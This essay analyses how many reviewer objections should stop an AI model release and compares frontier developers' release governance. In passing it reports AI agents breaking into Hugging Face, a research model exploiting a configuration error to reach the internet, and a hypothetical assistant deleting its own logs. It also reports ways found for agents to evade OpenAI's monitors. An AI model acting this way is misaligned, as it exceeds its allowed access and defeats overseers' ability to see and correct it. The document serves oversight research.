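Testers who have to rely on judgement will sometimes disagree, so a company needs a rule for how many objections stop a release. If one objection is enough, a single mistaken person can block a safe model, but if most of the team has to object, a dangerous model can go out over the objections of the few people who understood the problem. Fairly simple mathematics shows how fast the first risk falls and the second rises as the required number of objections increases.

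### When one person decides

Suppose first that one person decides, and she puts the chance that the model is dangerous at p. Blocking a dangerous model avoids a harm H, after subtracting what the delay costs. Blocking a safe model wastes the cost of the delay, D. She should block if

p × H > (1 − p) × D

Solving for p gives the threshold probability, above which blocking is the better choice:

p > D / (D + H)

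In the earlier stop-work example, the harm was $400 million and a 30-day pause cost $60 million. H is therefore $340 million, and the threshold is 60/400, or 15%.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derived it in the 1970s. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is how much treatment helps a sick patient and harm is how much it hurts a healthy one.

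They also add a weight for how much the decision-maker cares about one outcome relative to the other. This matters a lot for a model release, because the company pays for the delay while the harm may fall mostly on the public. A company that expected to bear only $100 million of the $400 million would accept a 30-day pause only if the chance of danger were at least 60%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice. If a reviewer has already lowered p because the harm probably won't happen, she shouldn't also lower H for that reason.

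### Ten reviewers

Now suppose that ten reviewers examine the model. Each independently flags a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.05. If each of n reviewers raises a flag with probability q, the binomial formula gives the chance of at least k flags:

P(at least k flags) = the sum, for i from k to n, of (n choose i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i)

Here "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. If one flag is enough to block a release, the sum reduces to 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is 1 − 0.4^10 for a dangerous model and 1 − 0.95^10 for a safe one. The last column of the table assumes that one release in twenty is dangerous.

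| Flags needed to block | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 40% | 12% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 8.6% | 38% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 82% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 0.1% | 98% |

A one-flag rule stops nearly every dangerous model, but about seven of every eight blocks are false alarms. Requiring a second flag avoids blocking about 300 safe models in every 1,000 releases, and lets through one more dangerous model in about every 13,000 releases. One flag is therefore better than two only if H is more than about 3,800 times D. Two flags are better than three if H is more than about 134 times D.

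The company can also use the number of flags to judge how worried it should be. If exactly one of ten reviewers flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 5% to about 0.03%. The chance falls despite the flag because the other nine reviewers stayed silent. Each of them would probably have flagged a dangerous model, so their combined silence is strong evidence that the model is safe.

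With $400 million at stake and each day's delay costing $2 million, these probabilities translate into the longest pause worth paying for, if the pause is certain to uncover and fix any danger:

| Reviewers who flag the model | Chance that it is dangerous | Longest pause worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.03% | About an hour |
| 2 of 10 | 0.7% | A day and a half |
| 3 of 10 | 18% | Five weeks |
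| 4 of 10 | 86% | Nearly six months |

The number of people needed to block a release should depend on the kind of block. One worried person might be enough to hold a release for an hour while someone checks, but not for a month.

### When all ten share a blind spot

These results depend heavily on the reviewers being independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same test, and a fault in it hides 30% of dangers. Each reviewer flags a model with a hidden danger only 5% of the time, the same rate as for a safe model. The two-flag rule still stops 99.8% of the visible dangers but only 8.6% of the hidden ones, so it catches about 72% overall (0.7 × 99.8% + 0.3 × 8.6%).

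A company that checked its reviewers' records one at a time could easily miss this. It would find that each had flagged 43.5% of dangerous models. If it assumed the reviewers were independent, it would expect ten of them to catch 97% under a two-flag rule, and would think itself far safer than it was.

Hiring more of the same kind of reviewer hardly helps. With twenty reviewers and a three-flag rule, the company still catches about 72% of dangerous models, because the first ten reviewers already found nearly everything the test could reveal. Under a two-flag rule it catches 78%, but only because false alarms rise to 26% and some of them happen to involve dangerous models.

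Adding one reviewer with a different method helps much more. Suppose an eleventh person uses a test that reveals visible and hidden dangers equally well, but is otherwise no better than the rest. If her flag counts as one of the two needed to block a release, the company catches about 78% of dangers. If she can block alone, it catches 89%, while false alarms rise from 8.6% to 13%. Counting flags equally wastes much of her information, because the others can't see the hidden dangers she finds and so can't supply the second flag. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position with GPT-4o. Their weak signal turned out to be right, and the company had no test for the fault.

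The same difficulty applies to a 1785 result about juries. The Marquis de Condorcet proved that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its chance of error approaches zero. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors usually see the same evidence, so their votes are not independent signs of the truth. A bigger jury may interpret that evidence better, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

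Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension. In the example of the faulty test, the reviewers are independent if we consider only the dangers the test hides, but they are useless for catching those dangers. When we average over all dangers, the reviewers are of some use, but their judgments are no longer independent.

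### Trading one error for the other

The ten-reviewer example is a version of a problem that the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared two ways for a pair of fallible people to choose projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both people approve it, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough.

If two reviewers independently approve a given project with probability p, a hierarchy, which needs both approvals, accepts it with probability p², and a polyarchy, which needs only one, accepts it with probability p(2 − p). The polyarchy's probability is higher for any p between 0 and 1, so it accepts more good projects and more bad ones, however skilled the reviewers are. Changing the structure without improving anyone's judgement therefore reduces either wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances and increases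 the other.

Two reviewers from the example would each approve 95% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. If both must approve, so that each holds a veto, the company releases 90% of safe models and 16% of dangerous ones. If either can approve, it releases nearly all the safe ones and 64% of the dangerous ones. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the reviewers disagree. In this example, about 21% of the models they disagree on would be dangerous, so a veto is worth having if H is more than about four times D.

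Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. As a committee grows, the best number of required approvals rises by less than the number of new members, so the number of objections needed to block should rise too. A company that expands its panel from ten to twenty members but keeps a one-flag rule would block 64% of safe models instead of 40%.

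Sah and Stiglitz assumed that everyone wants the same thing, that reviewers pass on only a yes or a no, and that each person's error rates stay the same under any rule. The last assumption is the most doubtful, and they relaxed it themselves. They found that each person sets a lower standard in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, because a colleague will check the same project. Similarly, each of ten people with vetoes might be less careful than one person with the only veto.

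The main objection is that the two pure structures are rarely the best. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that either one is usually somewhat inefficient. That agrees with the ten-reviewer table, where the extreme rules (one flag, or all ten) are best only if one kind of error is vastly worse than the other.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group of people who all mean well can still do something harmful if any one of them can do it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The country with the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and in a large group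 that estimate is usually too high.

In their model, each person's estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error, and each person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, at least one wrongly goes ahead about half the time.

Vetoes create the same problem. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed", and mention the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. If a model's true value is +1, a reviewer with the same random errors would wrongly think it harmful 16% of the time. If ten such reviewers each hold a veto, the chance that at least one blocks it is 82%.

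The curse can also favour release across the industry but caution within a company. If five developers each have a similar dangerous model, the most optimistic of them will probably release it. But when ten reviewers at one of those developers hold vetoes, the decision there falls to the most pessimistic reviewer. A veto that looks too cautious within one company may therefore partly offset the industry's bias towards release, though it can't stop the other four developers from releasing their models.

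Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool their information before deciding, or hold a majority vote, which performs nearly as well as perfect knowledge in their five-person example. Someone who can't consult the others can ask what she should believe if she were the only one who wanted to act. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if her estimate of the action's value is above 1, rather than above zero. A reviewer with a veto would apply the same correction in reverse, and let through a machine learning model that looked only slightly harmful.

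This reasoning assumes that everybody cares about the common good and that their errors are independent and average to zero. It also treats a wrong block and a wrong release as symmetric. A company can usually lift a block a week later, but it may not be able to undo a release. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder when people can reverse the action, which is a reason to worry less about vetoes than about releases.

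Critics of Bostrom and colleagues mainly object that people already conform too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and points out that groups punish dissenters in many ways. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history on balance, and that it seems to imply Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. If fear already keeps most worried engineers silent, telling them to defer to their colleagues would make things worse.

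In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should still pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch the danger. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. His drug example suggests that an early reviewer can be more lenient than the last person to check a model before launch.

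### Why people vote differently when one veto is enough

The calculations so far assume that reviewers report what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a rule requiring unanimity can give honest people a reason not to. Unanimous juries may therefore protect the innocent less than many people think. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case the others have presumably seen evidence of guilt, so a juror with private doubts may reasonably conclude that the doubts are wrong and vote to convict too.

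When every juror reasons like this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring unanimity may produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

A release that needs everyone's approval has the same structure. Suppose each of the ten reviewers can block the model for 30 days, and they can't talk to one another. A worried reviewer reasons that her veto matters only if the other nine approve. If they were all reporting honestly, their approval would mean the chance of danger was about 0.03%, far below the 15% threshold, so she would keep quiet. But if worried reviewers always kept quiet, she would learn nothing from the others' approval and would use her veto. In equilibrium, each worried reviewer uses her veto about 24% of the time.

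The company then stops about 78% of dangerous models and blocks 11% of safe ones. If blocking a release takes three flags and reviewers vote honestly, it stops 98.8% of dangerous models and blocks 1.2% of safe ones. Reviewers would have no reason to vote dishonestly under that rule, because a worried reviewer's flag changes the outcome only if exactly two others have flagged the model, and three flags out of ten put the chance of danger above the threshold. Under the one-veto rule, doubling the panel to twenty would slightly lower the share of dangerous models stopped, to about 77%.

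Sah and Stiglitz had also considered whether committee members would vote strategically, and concluded that they would follow their own evidence. But they compared following the evidence only with doing the opposite, while Feddersen and Pesendorfer also let jurors ignore it.

Their result assumes that jurors share a goal, vote without talking first, and are sophisticated enough to consider when their votes matter. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* challenges this result by letting jurors communicate and by allowing for mistrials, which happen when a jury can't agree. Under those conditions, jurors often have good reason to vote honestly, and unanimity can work well. This objection applies strongly to a model release because reviewers normally talk to each other, and a block usually leads to more work on the model rather than a permanent ban. The danger of strategic silence seems greatest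 where a company collects approvals separately on a form.

### Pressure, repeated votes and further tests

Fear changes the results more than strategy does. Suppose two out of three reviewers who would flag a model keep quiet because they worry about their careers. Each reviewer then flags a dangerous model 20% of the time and a safe one 1.7% of the time. The three-flag rule, which stopped 98.8% of dangerous models without fear, now stops only 32%. A two-flag rule stops 62%, and a one-flag rule stops 89%. The one-flag rule also blocks 15% of safe models, down from 40% without fear. A company with frightened staff should therefore require fewer flags, although reducing the fear would be better.

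Pressure on the whole team is worse, because an executive who tells everyone how much the launch matters may silence all ten at once, which has much the same effect as a shared blind spot. The rule also affects how much pressure it takes to unblock a release. If exactly three people have flagged a model under a three-flag rule, a manager needs to persuade only one of them to withdraw the flag. If each of the three held a veto, the manager would have to persuade them all, but each would also be easier to blame.

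Repeated votes can undermine any of these rules, just as rerunning a failed safety test can. In the 1986 model, each project is screened only once, but a company could put a blocked model to five new panels. Under the three-flag rule, that would raise a dangerous model's chance of being released from 1.2% to about 6%.

If 88% of blocks are false alarms, as under the one-flag rule, managers will learn to expect the next one to be false too. Reviewers may then become reluctant to flag anything, in which case the error rates in the table would no longer hold.

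The biggest omission is that a company can usually pause briefly and run another test, rather than release the model or block it for a month. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) deals with the same choice in medicine and replaces the single threshold with two. A doctor should not treat the patient below the lower threshold, should treat without further tests above the upper one, and should test first in between and use the result to decide.

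Suppose that an extra test takes five days, which costs $10 million, and gives the right answer 90% of the time for both safe and dangerous models. If the model fails, the company pauses for 30 days and fixes it. With the same $400 million at stake, the company should release the model at once if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 5%, pause at once if it is above 50%, and run the test if it is in between. If three of the ten reviewers flag the model, the chance is 18%, which justifies the test. If four do, it is 86%, which justifies the full pause. The test has to be a new one, because if it has the same fault as the test the reviewers relied on, a pass is almost no evidence about the dangers they missed.

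## Who can block a release at a frontier developer today?

A rule about how many objections should stop a release is useful only if the company recognises the objectors' power to stop it. None of the six frontier developers compared here has published a rule letting an individual engineer veto a release, and most leave the final decision to executives. OpenAI has come closest by expecting ordinary staff to pause research work in some circumstances, though only after an automated alarm.

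The table shows who does what under each company's own rules. It includes changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026, but for the other four companies it uses the versions covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 comparison of 12 companies' frameworks. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so some of the four have probably issued newer documents.

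| Company and document | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), with additions from August to November 2026 | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Covered for the most dangerous models, which now need a review before staff use them |
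| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) for the decision roles; version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 | Staff | Staff who report on the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general control of the company | Partly covered, through risk reports |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Staff | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | Nobody named | Covered for large-scale use of some models that could speed up AI research |
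| Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff | Staff who write the case for deployment | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named, though the board has oversight | No separate approval |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Staff, with outside experts where needed | Research and product teams | A leadership team | Nobody named | Limits on who can use high-risk models |
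| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Staff | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | No condition for halting development |

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, hack well-defended systems, or speed up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the framework's "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "critical" level needs them during development.

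The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but it depends heavily on the executives it advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, and so could recommend a launch that every other member opposed. The chief executive or his designee can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster".

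The last rule sensibly prevents a group from blocking a model indefinitely by repeatedly asking for one more test, without ever having to conclude that the model is dangerous. But executives could also use it to avoid advice they expect to dislike.

Any employee may at least ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. An engineer could therefore find out if the chief executive had overridden that recommendation.

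OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision or order a different course. When the company made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management in September 2024, it announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general obtained stronger terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee can now require more safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets all of the company's own thresholds. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

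This is a real veto, since the chief executive can't overrule it, but directors hold it rather than peers. The committee can demand reports from management, but it depends on others to tell it when there is a problem to ask about. In 2022, OpenAI's directors learned from an employee that Microsoft had bypassed the joint Deployment Safety Board.

Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has ever used its power to block a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

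### OpenAI's new requirements in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company extended its public-release checks to the research stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, lists an evaluation that can block a model before internal use. The evaluation tests alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

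OpenAI described a more general rule on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees use the model outside the research environment, and another before it reaches outside users. Six days later, Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) that OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. The company's spokesperson probably meant these reviews.

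The first review matters because without it, a company that can't release a model might keep using it internally. But EconoTimes does not report who conducts the reviews or whether an executive can waive them. If the reviewers answer to the executive who wants the launch, they will face much the same pressure as Google's reviewers did over Bard.

A rule for research work comes closer to stop-work authority. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm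 is false.

Under this rule, work stops when there is doubt, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers instead had to show that launching was unsafe. The people who make the decision under this rule can also understand the alarm, and OpenAI's description includes no step for asking an executive first.

The rule applies only when a monitor flags a problem, so it doesn't help an engineer who is worried about something the monitor missed. It also covers only training and testing, so it gives nobody a say over the launch. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

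OpenAI stopped work again that autumn. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. It is unclear whether the paged teams or executives ordered the pause. EconoTimes reports that a system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, and that the most capable research models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

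OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those written by aviation and nuclear companies. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on the rules at the time. Someone would have to judge whether each safety case was good enough, and that person's sign-off could be a stronger check than any power OpenAI's staff have now.

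### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version relies more on openness. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its deployed models. The version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps this structure and has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

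Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Its executives are therefore as free to stop as before. But an engineer who wants them to stop will more often have to argue that continuing is a bad decision, rather than that it would break a promise, as she could under the first version of the policy.

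The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took the post in 2024. Under version 2.2, the last before the policy's rewrite, staff reported on a model's abilities to this officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who decided together whether to deploy it. Before deploying it, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the staff's report and any internal feedback on it.

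Directors would therefore have seen an engineer's criticism next to the favourable conclusion, which is roughly what Google's reviewers lacked. But Amodei and the officer only had to inform the directors, not get their approval.

Release decisions have become harder to make by rule. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A blocking evaluation with a clear pass mark limits the discretion of whoever is in charge, but as the evidence gets vaguer, the outcome depends more on that person's judgment.

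Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 let them report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also required protection from retaliation and a way to reach the board if the report was about the officer. A new reporting policy, adopted internally in February 2026 and published in March, added more channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. An engineer who isn't sure what the scaling policy requires may be much more willing to ask a question than to accuse her boss.

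### The board and the Trust after Anthropic's listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic created it to keep investors from having the only say over the company. The trust doesn't approve model releases. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could appoint directors who might restrain or replace the chief executive, but the release would surely happen first.

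Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the Trust regularly. These changes should make it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer or keep information from the trustees, but they don't let the Trust hold a model back while a review is under way.

Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq by late November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release, before the listing or since. A listing doesn't by itself remove the Trust's power to elect directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against the shareholders' and could defend a costly delay in court.

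Still, the listing could make delays harder in practice. The company now has many more shareholders, and if they disliked a delay, its share price would fall at once. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. But securities law now penalises the company if it misleads investors, including about how it makes safety decisions.

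### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

METR found that nine of the 12 companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All six companies in the table have conditions for halting deployment, and all except xAI have them for development too. Somebody still has to decide whether a model meets these conditions.

Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind asks staff to write a safety case when a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels". An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. An earlier version of the framework named the company's AGI Safety Council, made up of its own senior people, as an example of such a body. Version 3.0 also requires this kind of review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. On paper, this went further than most competitors'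 policies in September 2025.

Of the four developers, Microsoft is the clearest about who decides. Staff send the responsible executive officers the test results and a recommendation, in which they must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. The officers or their delegates then approve or reject the recommendation. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

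At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Under its framework, Meta would keep a "high" risk model within a small research group and stop developing a "critical" risk model that it couldn't make safer. The board would struggle to override Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

xAI relies more on numbers. Its 2025 framework set limits for deployment, such as answering fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests on its tests. A fixed limit can protect a tester, because she only has to report the result. But the limit has to be strict enough to matter. For honesty, xAI required only that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK, which pressures models to say things they don't believe. The framework also sets out procedures that xAI "may utilize", as METR quotes it, and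 it doesn't name anyone who must act on a bad result.

### What an ordinary engineer can start

Suppose that Ines, the tester whose coding assistant deletes its own logs, works at OpenAI. The company's Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and a few missing logs may have nothing to do with such harms, so the launch might not breach it. If she does suspect a breach, she can report it under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate such reports, but not to hold the launch while it investigates, so it could still release the assistant on Thursday even if she reports on Monday.

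Ines has one other route, which OpenAI described in November. Employees can flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group takes up any dispute about disclosing it. This is unusual because an ordinary employee's disagreement can reach a formal body without a manager's approval. But the group would decide what the public learns about an incident that has already happened.

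At Anthropic, an engineer can ask informally whether a launch complies with the company's policy, or report it anonymously if she thinks it doesn't. Microsoft also accepts anonymous reports about its framework and promises protection from retaliation. xAI's framework mentions employees' right to take concerns about imminent threats to government agencies. The Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks describe reviews by teams and leaders but no comparable procedure for an individual employee with concerns.

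So Ines can escalate a concern at all six companies, but doing so doesn't pause the release at any of them. Her best chance of an automatic pause would be for OpenAI's monitors to detect the deletions during training, before anyone had scheduled a launch.

### Two blocks from Washington

The US government has twice acted to restrict access to a frontier developer's models, a power no engineer inside the company has. By June 2026 a Commerce Department directive had led Anthropic to withdraw access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. That month two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

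The directive took effect after release and took away something customers were already using, while the request to OpenAI only delayed a release. The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because its main rival had just withdrawn two models. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped to offer GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. OpenAI later released it.

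Officials acted because of security concerns. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos, and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Intervention on security grounds would not help a tester who was worried that a model deceives its users. Outsiders also can't easily check such interventions, which is true of the companies' own decisions too. The public learned about the request from a leaked memo and an anonymous source.

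President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June telling agencies to set up a process for testing new models before release. That process was also to be voluntary, so developers did not routinely need government approval to release a model, whereas Merrell had needed it to sell thalidomide.

### How the rules have worked under pressure

These documents cannot show what happens when an adviser opposes a release that the chief executive strongly wants. There is no public case of a formal body at any of the six companies stopping a model that the chief executive wanted to release. That could mean that executives usually listen to advisers, that the bodies usually agree with executives, or that everyone involved has kept such disputes private.

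In the known cases where developers used formal powers to review a model, the model was still released. In August 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests of the company's delayed open-weight model and concluded that it did not reach the high level of danger, which cleared the way for release. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under its policy because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but it hasn't made clear which person or body decided.

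GPT-6 Astra was the first hard test of OpenAI's rule on critical models. Under the text of the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It nevertheless continued some training and testing of Astra under tighter controls during the August pause. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that the model was critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard, applied it, and decided when it had met it, although its judgement may well have been correct and the pause was expensive.

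The standard was also unfinished. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after determining that Astra might be critical, it was still promising the update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it mostly leaves out how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Without a stated level of confidence, an engineer can't easily show that the company has fallen short.

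OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A tester who relies on a written threshold could therefore lose it because of another company's actions.

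Employees at these companies with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

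Outside reviewers have begun to compare the rules with practice and have found gaps. In October 2026 METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two researchers with deep access to the company had found, in three weeks of tests, several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The company has since widened that coverage. In November METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

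These reviews covered models and monitors more than how executives treat people who object. That may change, because OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that include discussions with employees. An assessor who can talk privately to the testers could ask whether any of them had opposed a launch, and what happened next.

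## Could a formal peer veto work at a frontier developer?

Mills reported in Axios in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their companies can safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back.

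Neither reply gave the worried employees any power over a release. A formal peer veto would, but a badly designed one could block safe models for months, or go unused while the developer released a dangerous model.

### What OpenAI has already proposed

The closest published model is OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them. After a team writes the safety case for a training run, another staff member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the result, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI said it was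 still putting these recommendations into practice.

OpenAI's veto belongs to senior leaders and covers training rather than deployment, so it isn't a peer veto. The person who writes the dissent report can find a serious fault and still have no power to stop anything. But OpenAI has accepted that one person's objection should be able to halt very expensive work, and that disagreeing should be somebody's job. A peer veto would give some of the same power to the people who test the models.

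### A concrete design

Suppose a developer appoints eleven reviewers for each model when testing begins. It draws ten of them by lot from the staff qualified to run its standard safety tests. The eleventh examines the model in another way, such as by using it for ordinary work for a week. The reviewers can object to any deployment, including internal use.

Other employees can take evidence to a reviewer but can't stop a release themselves. If each of 5,000 employees had a one-in-1,000 chance of objecting to a safe model, at least one of them almost certainly would.

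| Who objects | Longest hold | What happens during the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | One day | The other reviewers read the objection and answer it |
| Three of the ten, or the eleventh alone | Five days | Staff run a new test for the suspected fault |
| Four of the ten, or anyone above if the model fails the new test | 30 days | Engineers fix the model and reviewers test it again |

One reviewer's flag can justify holding a release for a day because the other reviewers' findings aren't known yet. In the earlier example, where one release in twenty is dangerous, a single flag raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 39% if the other nine reviewers haven't finished looking. The chance falls to almost nothing only once those nine have found no problem. About four in ten safe releases would be held for a day. If each day of delay costs $2 million, these holds would cost less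 than $1 million per release on average.

With three flags, the chance of danger is 18%, which is high enough to justify another test. If the new test is right 90% of the time, a failure raises the chance to about 66%, and a pass lowers it to about 2%.

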